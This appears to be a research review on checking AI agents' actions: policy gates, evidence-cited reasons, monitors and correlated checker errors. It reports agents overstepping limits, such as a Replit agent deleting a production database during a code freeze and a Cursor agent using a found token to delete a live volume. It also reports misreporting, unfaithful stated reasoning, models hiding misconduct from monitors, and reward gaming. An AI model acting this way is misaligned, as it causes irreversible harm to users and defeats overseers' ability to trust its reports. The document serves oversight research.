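The method caught all 11 forbidden writes, but the way they were selected guaranteed this. Im counted a run among the 11 only if the annotators had rejected the write decision and the agent had made a write that the answer key didn't expect, and the method tests for exactly that second condition. Its results on the other runs are more informative. It wrongly failed only 2 of the 55 fully correct runs, fewer than Sol did, but it missed 29 of the 53 wrong write decisions. In 25 of those 29, the task called for a write and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

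A live service has no answer key, so Im suggests that a company could specify in advance whether each type of request should lead to a write. This would work for a question about baggage, which should never change a booking. But whether a cancellation request should lead to a write or a refusal depends on the ticket. To know which, the company has to apply its cancellation rules to the record, and that is most of the work of building a gate.

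### Gates that read a shortened record

Im also tested whether gates could prevent forbidden writes. Unlike Reddy and colleagues' gates, which read the database directly, these relied on a model. Before each write, gpt-4.1-mini received the policy and a digest of the conversation, and decided whether the evidence supported the write. Im tested four settings:

| Setting | What happened when the verifier rejected a write |
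|---|---|
| No gates | There was no verifier |
| Verification | The system recorded the rejection, but the write still ran |
| Correction | The agent could revise the write twice, and then the last version ran |
| Safe termination | The agent could revise the write twice, and then the system blocked it and ended the run |

Only the last setting could stop an agent that kept proposing a forbidden write. Im compared it with using no gates and found no significant reduction in forbidden writes for either agent model in either domain. The most promising result was for gpt-4.1-mini on the airline tasks, where the forbidden write happened only without gates in 11 pairs of matching runs and only with them in 4. For gpt-4.1, there were 9 pairs of each kind. Retail had almost no forbidden writes to prevent, and the gates may have done harm there. With gpt-4.1, the agent chose correctly between writing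 and not writing only without gates in 17 pairs and only with them in 4, but that difference was not significant after Im corrected for running eight tests.

Im traced two of the retail failures to the digest, which contained the latest 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters. If the digest exceeded 6,000 characters, it was reduced to the latest 8 messages.

In one run, a customer asked for a permitted change to an order. The policy required the order to be pending. The tool result showed that it was, but the status began at character 950 of 1,304, and the digest had cut it off. The verifier rejected the change five times, mostly because it found no confirmation that the order was pending, and the system then ended the run.

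In the other run, the customer had proved her identity early in the conversation. Five long tool results pushed the digest over its limit, so it shrank to 8 messages and no longer included that step. The verifier rejected her valid cancellation and return requests three times, twice on the grounds that she hadn't authenticated herself, and the agent gave up on the change. In both runs, the LLM judge passed the polite conversation that resulted.

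The verifier's reasoning was sound given the digest it received, so a stronger model with the same digest might well have made the same mistake. A more reliable fix would be to give the verifier the order status as a separate field, or to have the program look up any fact missing from the digest. Im later found a similar fault in the material for the human annotators and fixed it before they began.

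The fault probably affected other retail runs, since 59% of retail tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% in the airline domain. It could explain why the gates seemed to do more harm in retail. But Im confirmed the fault only in these two runs, didn't measure how much of the overall difference it caused, and didn't repeat the experiment with a repaired digest.

The fault is a weaker explanation for the gates' failure to prevent forbidden writes. In both traced runs, the missing evidence made the verifier reject something it should have allowed. But Im's counts imply that 51 of the 300 airline runs with the strictest gates still contained a forbidden write, compared with 58 of 300 without gates. The strictest gates let a write run only after the verifier had approved it, so the verifier must have wrongly approved the forbidden write in each of those 51 runs. Missing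 text could have contributed if it hid a fact that ruled out the request, but neither traced case shows this. The verifier was also the same small model that, as a judge, had passed nearly every forbidden write even when it had the policy and the complete transcript.

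## How consistency checks reduce unexplained decisions

An agent that cancels a ticket without opening the reservation may get the right outcome by luck, and a gate will allow the cancellation if the ticket qualifies. To prevent such unexplained decisions, a developer can make the agent state its reasons before or with each action and cite a stored item for each one, such as a tool result or a policy clause. A checker then compares each reason with the item it cites. If the item doesn't support the reason, the system can require a revision, block the action or refer it to a person.

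Researchers have built most parts of this arrangement, but they have mainly measured how well it detects unsupported claims. There is much less evidence that it reduces unexplained decisions.

### A record of one refusal

In the design that *Work Agents* (2026) describes, the program around the agent records each decision together with the goal it serves, the constraints that applied and references to the evidence. For the customer who wants to cancel a two-day-old economy ticket, the record could look like this:

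```

SOURCE
REQUEST  cancel reservation R1, "my plans changed"    message 2
FACTS    booked 3 May, 14:10                          tool result 4
         cabin is economy                             tool result 4
         no insurance                                 tool result 4
         airline has cancelled neither flight         tool result 5
         neither flight has departed                  tool result 5
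         time now is 5 May, 15:30                     system clock
RULE     cancel only if booked in the last 24 hours,
         or cancelled by the airline, or business
         class, or insured for this reason            policy
VERDICT  no condition holds
ACTION   refuse, no write
```

The checker opens each source and compares it with the fact listed beside it. Code can do this here because every fact is a date, a category or a yes-or-no value. Code can also apply the rule to the facts and confirm that the action fits the verdict. A refusal doesn't write any data, so this check has to run before the message reaches the customer.

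If the agent had never opened the reservation, it would have no tool result to cite and would have to look the reservation up first. With that result, it could explain a decision that would otherwise have gone unexplained.

The developer also has to decide which sources count. *PolicyGuide* accepts facts about eligibility only from tool results, but accepts the customer's choices and consent from her messages.

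A verifier shouldn't treat the agent's own messages as evidence. In *PolicyGuard*, the verifier approved a payment because the agent had claimed that a gift card with a $200 balance covered a $192 fare difference. It also approved a booking because the agent had claimed that a flight existed on the requested date. The tools rejected both calls, so neither mistake changed the database.

An agent can also cite a real record that is about the wrong thing. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads the amount of one charge and then refunds a different charge of the same amount. The amounts match, but the agent never verified anything about the charge it refunded.

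### Checking reasons before the action runs

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, built a checker that works before a tool call takes effect. The agent fills in a form with fields such as the purpose of the call, the expected effect, the policy rules it relies on, the risk, and any untrusted content involved. The server compares these fields with facts it holds itself. For an amount, the test is:

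```
amount in the call  ≤  amount in the explanation  ≤  amount the request allows
```

The consistency check denies an action if it finds a contradiction, and refers it to human review if evidence is missing or uncertain. The server then applies the strictest verdict from this check and its ordinary permission checks. An agent therefore can't gain permission for an action by explaining it convincingly.

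Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test cases. In 96 of them, the explanation or the call contradicted a stored fact. They compared the full check with three weaker versions.

| What the check required | Contradictory cases allowed (of 96) |
|---|---|
| Any written justification | 60 |
| Every field filled in correctly | 55 |
| Fields that match the tool call | 35 |
| Fields that also match the request, the policy and other stored facts | 0 |

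The zero shows only that the software follows its specification, because the same researchers wrote the rules and the cases. The 35 is more informative. An agent can describe its call accurately and still do something the user didn't ask for, so a checker needs facts from outside the call.

Models must also be able to fill in the form. Four models produced explanations that led to the expected verdict in 71 of 96 first attempts, and in 66 of 96 after feedback from the checker. The total may have fallen because every explanation went back for a second attempt, including those that were already right. A live system should probably return only those that fail.

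### What the record has to keep

A checker can't test a reason if nobody stored the evidence. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, defines a support score for agents, the same share of supported claims as in document checking:

```
F = (1/|C|) × Σ [ g(c, E) = supported ]     summed over every claim c in C
```

C is the set of checkable claims, E is the evidence stored from that run, and g is the rule for judging whether the evidence supports a claim. The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If the output contains no checkable claims, the score is undefined, and the system should report this instead of giving a full score.

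Khatchadourian calls the formula "a target, not a validated grader", and could not calculate the score from the logs. The program rewrote the logs and left the tool outputs empty when an agent's decision changed between repeated runs of a case, which is when a reviewer would most want to see the evidence.

The logs from 2,957 runs on invented financial tasks contained decisions and tool names, but not tool results. On one set of data-quality problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three attempts on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, where a trade had a negative price, the agent quarantined the record in every attempt but called the tool for alerting a human in only one. Comparing decisions alone would miss that difference, and nobody can determine its cause without the tool results.

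Storing everything can expose sensitive data. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 real coding sessions and found text resembling passwords or access keys in the logs of 16. Their own record therefore leaves out all content. It keeps the type and order of events and links each entry to the previous one with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the entry. Reviewers can then detect tampering, but they can't see what a booking contained. An airline could compromise by storing the few values that the cancellation rule uses, as they were when the agent read them.

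Khan and Kumar K S also measured how often coding agents finished without evidence that their work was correct. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit (95% interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of 322 to-do items that agents marked complete after editing, 186 had no check between the edit and the mark. Some of that work was probably correct, but nothing in the session showed that it was.

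### Finding unsupported claims after a run

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that grades finished agent runs. In one example, a user asked for an updated household budget report and the agent replied that it was done. The saved report listed $1,147 in Amazon purchases, but the account data in the trace came to $1,832.48.

To reach a verdict, an investigating model searches the trace and the final files and proposes claims. Each claim comes with a type and an exact location:

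```
claim:     the stored house-fund goal is $20,000
type:      value in the final state
location:  budget.house_fund.goal
```

A separate verifier fetches whatever is at the location a claim cites. Code compares exact values, and a model judges anything that needs interpretation, given only the claim and the cited passage. A verdict can be based only on claims that pass, and Sauron stores those claims with the verdict as a record of its basis.

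Sauron achieved an F1 score of 0.96 on 2,586 human-labelled criteria across 100 personal-assistant runs, compared with 0.92 for the best earlier system. Grading cost about $3 a run. Sanayei and colleagues also inserted faults into 637 runs and paired each with a clean version. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. The closest competitor caught 84% and flagged 13%, even though it received the full trace.

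In tests, Sauron's F1 score fell by 0.15 without the trace but by only 0.03 without the separate verification of claims, and leaving out verification also cut the cost by 40%. Verification may be worth more to an auditor than that 0.03, because an auditor needs to rely on the receipt as well as the verdict.

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied the harder problem of finding important choices that an agent made without telling the user. One of their tests uses 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user commented on something the agent had done. A monitoring model must find the choice and cite the evidence for it. Their method first turns the trace into a graph that links each user demand to the agent's actions and responses.

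With the graph, all eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence more often, by 3 to 12 percentage points. But the best models still did so in only 61 of the 100 sessions. This kind of monitor can add to a record the agent keeps as it works, but it can't reliably reconstruct a missing one.

Sun and colleagues then built the method into Codex for five research tasks based on known problems. Codex disclosed all five key issues with the review and none without it. In one task, samples derived from the validation data had entered the training data and inflated the score. Codex traced them, told the user and kept the original version. The five chosen examples show that a review can change what an agent does, but not how often this happens.

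### Whether unexplained decisions become rarer

To measure a reduction in unexplained decisions, researchers would have to run the same agent with and without a check on its reasons and count the actions it took without evidence. Apart from the five Codex cases, Sanayei and colleagues and Sun and colleagues measured detection. Khatchadourian measured repeatability. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) suggests a closely related experiment as the useful next step. It would test whether an evidence-checking rule stops a model from relying on unsupported records without making it ignore sound ones.

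Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, measured a change in the reasons themselves. Their agents chose between options for a user, such as investments, while reading material that included fabricated endorsements and other manipulation. Each agent had to cite evidence for its reasons, and the researchers trained three small models with this reward:

```
reward = −1 + 1.5 × D + 0.5 × F
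```

D is 1 for the right choice and 0 for a wrong one. F is the average score a judge model gives the reasons, based on how well they are supported by trusted evidence. A right choice earns 1 with fully supported reasons and 0.5 with unsupported ones, while a wrong choice earns −0.5 at best.

| Model | Support for reasons, before | Support for reasons, after | Right choices, before | Right choices, after |
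|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62% | 91% | 54% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 99% | 59% | 71% |
| Marin-8B | 46% | 95% | 52% | 80% |

Part of the gain in support came from stating fewer reasons. After training, 15% to 23% of replies gave only one reason. Huang and colleagues also found a real improvement when they looked only at correct choices. Still, an agent can raise its score by leaving out a doubtful reason while continuing to rely on it. *ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) reports a similar effect for AI-written research. An evidence gate cut the rate of unsupported claims by 8.43 percentage points, or 63%, partly because the system made fewer claims.

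Lin and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and agent program on tasks that called for a single action, such as a refund. In 37% to 67% of the runs in which the agent acted, it did so before it had all the required evidence. Three of the combinations were right at least 95% of the time when asked to judge a proposed action, but completed at most 52% of the same cases when they had to investigate and act themselves.

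The researchers then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases and ran three of the agents on them. The agents still acted in 66 of 129 runs. When the researchers gave them the relevant tool responses as a package, the number fell to 45, although the drop was clear for only one of the three models. A warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect. A false assurance from the requester that the record had been checked cut the number to 22, perhaps because it drew attention to the missing record.

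Presenting the evidence together may reduce unsupported actions somewhat. But this experiment didn't measure the full mechanism, because no checker tested the agents' reasons. The weak effect of the warning suggests that telling agents to rely on evidence won't be enough, and that software should block an action until the agent has cited each required fact.

### Support, justification and cause

Consistency checks test only whether the record supports the reason an agent gives for an action. Whether that reason justifies the action under the policy, and whether it actually led the agent to act, are separate questions that these checks do not test.

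Suppose the airline agent refuses a cancellation "because the ticket is economy class". The reservation confirms the ticket class, but that alone doesn't justify the refusal, because an economy ticket can qualify through insurance or a recent booking. To test whether a reason justifies a decision, the checker has to apply the whole rule, as it does in the sample record. In Huang and colleagues' results, the evidence supported nearly everything the Llama model gave as a reason after training, yet 29% of its choices were wrong.

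Testing whether the rule caused the refusal is harder. The agent might have refused because the customer was rude and found the correct rule afterwards, and the record would look exactly the same as if the rule had been the reason.

Experiments give good reason to doubt that a model's stated reasoning reveals what caused its answer. In one common method, researchers add a hint to a question and look for cases where the hint determines the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time when they had relied on it.

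*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a model's final answer could be predicted from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered that activity to push the model towards a wrong answer, it often wrote an argument for the new answer. Some of these arguments had false premises, some had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow from them, and many had both faults. A consistency check could catch the false premises, and applying the rule could catch the bad inferences. Neither would catch a sound argument that the model wrote when its answer was already fixed.

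*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 research in which models' stated reasoning tended to be faithful when they needed it to solve the problem. It also cites a 2026 finding that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. An airline refusal is an easy decision for a current model, so it is probably closer to the second case.

### Reasons written to satisfy the check

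One objection to requiring an agent to give reasons is that it will make one up if it has none. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale is evidence only that a model can write rationales. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson in which healthy people also invented reasons for their own choices. Training could make the problem worse. Sanayei and colleagues cite research in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide their misconduct from it.

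Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), models chose between risky options, and asking for a one-sentence explanation made most of them choose more like an ideally rational agent. Asking for a full mathematical explanation often made their choices less rational than asking for the short one did. This gives modest support for short records with fixed fields.

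A checkable reason is useful even though the objection is right that it may not have caused the decision. If the record gives "no insurance" as a reason for refusal, the customer can appeal by producing her receipt. An auditor can test whether the facts and the rule justified the refusal. The auditor can also compare records across customers. If two people with the same facts got different outcomes, something outside the stated reasons probably made the difference.

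Developers can make it harder for an agent to pick convenient reasons by setting a fixed format for the record. The airline's record should always cover all four conditions, so that the agent can't cite one and ignore another that would have let the customer cancel.

The law already requires reasons for some decisions. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations entitle a person refused credit to the specific reasons, and the official commentary requires these to be factors the lender actually considered. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in decisions that are made entirely by automated means and have legal or similarly serious effects. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that this means the procedure and principles actually applied. The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation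 for some high-risk systems, but the EU has moved to postpone the Act's high-risk rules.

A refused ticket cancellation probably falls outside all of these duties. Where such a duty applies, support alone may not satisfy it, because the law requires the reasons actually used. A company can meet that standard more easily when a coded rule determines the decision, because the condition that failed is the actual cause of the refusal.

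## Errors that remain when every check has passed

An agent can cite evidence for every fact, follow a coded rule exactly, and still produce the wrong outcome because a record is false. Suppose an airline cancels flight 482, but an employee enters the cancellation under flight 428. A customer with an economy ticket on flight 428 asks whether her trip is going ahead. The agent opens the flight record, tells her that the airline has cancelled her flight, and offers a refund. She accepts and buys a seat with another airline at twice the price, but flight 428 leaves on time.

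Every check in this case works as designed.

| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | "The airline has cancelled your flight" with the flight record | Supported |
| Gate | The four cancellation conditions with the flight record | Allowed, because the airline cancelled the flight |
| Check after the write | The reservation with the expected result | The status is "cancelled", as expected |

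### Why neither check can detect a false record

As with the insurance purchase that never reached the database, both checks rely on the faulty record. The record would look the same if the airline really had cancelled flight 428, so a better gate or a more accurate checker wouldn't help. The airline needs evidence that would differ between the two situations, such as the crew schedule or the airport's list of departures.

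That evidence also has to come from a separate origin. If the airline's software sends passengers a text message based on the same mistyped entry, the message will seem to confirm the cancellation. Adding a second source also means someone has to decide what happens when the sources conflict, and sometimes they will conflict only because one updates more slowly. The extra lookup makes most sense for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

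Sometimes the independent evidence is already available. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) gives the example of a customer who wants a new shipping address on account 123. The support ticket contains a typo, so the agent updates account 132, and the customer database reports success. A check could catch this by comparing the update with the change the customer approved, because her approval doesn't depend on the ticket.

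Agents can also create false records themselves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A consistency checker that accepted any shared file as evidence could have made the same mistake. Reid and colleagues suggest tagging each file with its creator and the evidence behind it.

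An outdated source played a part in one of several outages that Amazon's retail site suffered in early 2026. According to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an old internal wiki. The company says AI wasn't the cause and blames its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread too far. AI's wider role is disputed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that this reference was removed before the meeting that discussed them. Amazon's statement doesn't mention whether anything checked the AI tool's advice. A consistency check would have passed the advice if it matched the wiki, but might have caught the error if the tool had drawn a wrong conclusion from the wiki.

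### Correct records and wrong outcomes

An action can also be wrong when the record is accurate and the policy allows it, because the user wanted something else. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and a hotel near a conference. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent without mentioning where the contractor lives. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. Nothing in the request contradicts the assumption, so the booking goes through.

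Errors that passed every check were common in both the JevAct tests and Im's study. A policy usually permits many actions, and the user may want only one of them.

Developers can limit the agent's permissions to what the user asked for. AAIF suggests a single-use permission, such as one change to the shipping address on account 123, so the update to account 132 would be forbidden. For the Sydney trip, Reid and colleagues suggest a form that requires a departure airport, so that the booking agent stops and asks for the airport if it is missing. Neither method helps if someone fills in a plausible but wrong value.

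Policies also leave out situations their authors didn't foresee. Suppose a customer dies and her daughter asks the airline to cancel an uninsured economy ticket bought two months ago. None of the four conditions holds, so the gate would reject the cancellation, and the agent could explain the refusal accurately. The airline might well have wanted to make an exception, but the policy doesn't include one. If the gate allows actions by default, it can let a harmful action through in a case nobody foresaw. The developer can have the agent refer unusual cases to a person, but the agent then has to recognise that a case is unusual.

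An agent can fail to take a required action without saying anything false. Suppose a customer asks whether she can still cancel a flight that leaves in two hours. The agent checks the reservation, tells her correctly that her ticket qualifies, and asks if she needs anything else. She thinks the cancellation is under way and closes the chat. The policy gate never runs because the agent never tried to change the reservation, and the consistency check finds only true statements. To catch this error, a separate program has to keep a list of open requests and alert someone before the deadline.

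Interrupted work carries a similar risk. In another of AAIF's examples, a web page changes while an agent is filling in a form, and the agent guesses where to resume and skips a required field. AAIF recommends storing each confirmed step outside the model, so that the agent can continue from the right place.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Several agents can cause harm together even when each follows its rules. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a daily allowance of calls to a paid service. Each agent makes only permitted calls, but together they use up the allowance early, so all their tasks stall, including those of agents that made few calls. Within one company, a gateway can prevent this by counting all the calls and giving each agent a quota.

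Agents at different companies may have no shared gateway to do the counting. Suppose two competing shops each use an agent to set prices, and each agent may raise a price by one dollar at a time. If each raises its price whenever the other does, customers soon pay much more, although no single change breaks either shop's rules and the agents never communicate. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms weren't language models, but language-model agents have behaved similarly in experiments with simulated markets. Only someone who can compare prices across the shops, such as a marketplace operator or a regulator, is likely to notice the pattern.

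Two companies can also read the same record differently. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share this order:

```
order_item     =  coffee
delivery_date  =  03-07-2026
quantity       =  18
```

The buyer expects 18 bags on 7 March, while the supplier plans to deliver 18 crates on 3 July. Each company's gate can approve the order, and each agent's statements match the record as its own company reads it. A shared format prevents this mismatch only if the companies also agree on what the fields mean.

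Mistakes that involve two companies are harder to reverse because the buyer can't cancel the supplier's commitment on its own. Reid and colleagues recommend contracts that define the important terms, set a cancellation period for high-value orders, and specify how to resolve disputes.

### Why a second check adds less than expected

Adding another check seems an obvious way to catch more errors. If two checks each miss 20% of bad actions and their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. But a case that is hard for one check is often hard for the other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for errors that two models share, and it applies equally to two checks. Here p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses:

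```
both miss  =  p₁p₂  +  ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

ρ = 0:      0.04
ρ = 0.5:    0.04 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4  =  0.12
ρ = 1:      0.04 + 1.0 × 0.4 × 0.4  =  0.20
```

One check misses 200 of 1,000 bad actions. A second check with the same miss rate would catch 160 of those if its misses were independent of the first check's, but only 80 if the correlation between them were 0.5.

False records are one cause of such correlation. Suppose 5% of bad actions rest on a false record that every check reads, so every check misses them. If each check still misses 20% overall, it must miss about 15.8% of the other bad actions. Even if those remaining misses are independent, the totals are:

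```
two checks miss:     0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158²  =  7.4%
three checks miss:   0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³  =  5.4%
```

However many checks the developer adds, the total can't fall below 5% while they all rely on the same record.

Language models also share errors when the evidence is sound. The most relevant measurements come from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested nine models from seven families on whether one text supports, contradicts or leaves open another. This is essentially the task of a consistency checker. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would be worth as much as the whole panel:

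```
effective votes  =  k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)  =  9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)  =  2.2
```

With the same correlation, adding models to the panel could never raise the number of effective votes above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would have been expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On a second set of items, the vote scored 77.7% and the best model 84.2%.

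The correct answer for each item was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable interpretations. Kohli also counted every kind of wrong answer, whereas the formula for two checks covers only misses. As a rough guide, though, if two checks each miss 20% of problems and their misses have a correlation of 0.39, about 10% of problems would get past both.

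Models often fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers. Agreement on wrong answers was higher in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

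Using models from different developers is a common remedy for shared errors, but Gorbett and colleagues found that it helped little. They used simple classifiers to read verdicts on factual claims from the internal activity of 15 open models. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for same-family pairs and 0.26 for mixed pairs, yet both models accepted the same false claim almost as often in mixed pairs (8.9%) as in same-family pairs (9.8%). With another type, mixed pairs did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). The rate of shared misses depends on each model's own miss rate as well as on the correlation, so a less accurate model can cancel the benefit of mixing families.

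Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The count is small, and a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern. Shared errors may be a greater problem in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

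None of these studies paired a language model with a coded gate. The two fail for different reasons, so their misses may be less correlated, but a false record can still cause both to fail if both rely on it. To estimate how often both checks fail, a developer should count the labelled cases that both miss rather than multiply their separate miss rates.

Developers can find some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues suggest giving two checkers a claim and its opposite, such as "the flight has departed" and "the flight has not departed". If both checkers accept both claims, they must have made the same error. The test misses cases where both accept only the false claim, because those look like ordinary agreement.

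### Three documented incidents

Well-known incidents mostly involve a control that was missing or didn't cover the action. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight after a grandmother's death. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline didn't allow. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the chatbot's message linked to the correct information. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate and awarded $650.88 in damages, according to CTV News.

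Nothing stopped the chatbot from giving an answer that contradicted the page it linked to, so an effective consistency check was missing. A gate on writes would not have prevented the harm, which came from what the chatbot told the customer.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the production database of a user, Jason Lemkin. The Stack reports that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, a control that had been missing. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. A test of the restore function could have shown that the agent's statement was false.

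The PocketOS case of April 2026 is different because a suitable control existed but didn't cover the method the agent used. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its database with the hosting company Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete a live storage volume through Railway's programming interface.

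The token gave access to the whole account, so Railway's permission check passed as designed. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but its API deleted the volume at once and made the backups look unavailable. The outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS's founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

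None of these incidents involved a gate and a consistency check that both ran and passed. This is weak evidence that errors rarely pass both, because an error that passes every check triggers no alert. Reid and colleagues point out that public databases mainly record dramatic failures, and that companies have little reason to publish the subtler ones they find internally.

### Limiting the damage

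Defenders of these controls reply that a control that can't prevent an error is still worth having if it limits the damage or makes the error visible. Reid and colleagues distinguish prevention controls from recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and reduce its consequences. Railway's 48-hour delay is a recovery control because it lets the owner get the data back after an agent deletes the wrong database, though it doesn't make the deletion less likely.

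The same approach would help with the mistyped flight. Suppose 150 passengers have tickets on flight 428. The airline could pause automatic refunds after ten cancellations on one flight and have an employee confirm the flight's status with the operations team. This rule does not test whether records are false, but the false entry could affect at most ten bookings before a person looked into it.

Decision records help once someone discovers the mistake. If each refund record includes the flight entry the decision relied on, the airline can search for every decision based on that entry and contact the customers, perhaps in time to restore their seats. Without those citations, it would have to reconstruct the cases from conversations or wait for complaints. AAIF argues similarly for narrow permissions, which limit what a mistaken agent can change and make the log easier to interpret.

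Recovery works only if someone notices the error while the company can still reverse the action. A 48-hour undo period doesn't help if the owner discovers a deletion on the third day. An airline can't restore a seat after the flight has left, or take back a confidential document that an agent has emailed to a stranger. For actions like these, the company needs independent evidence before the agent acts.
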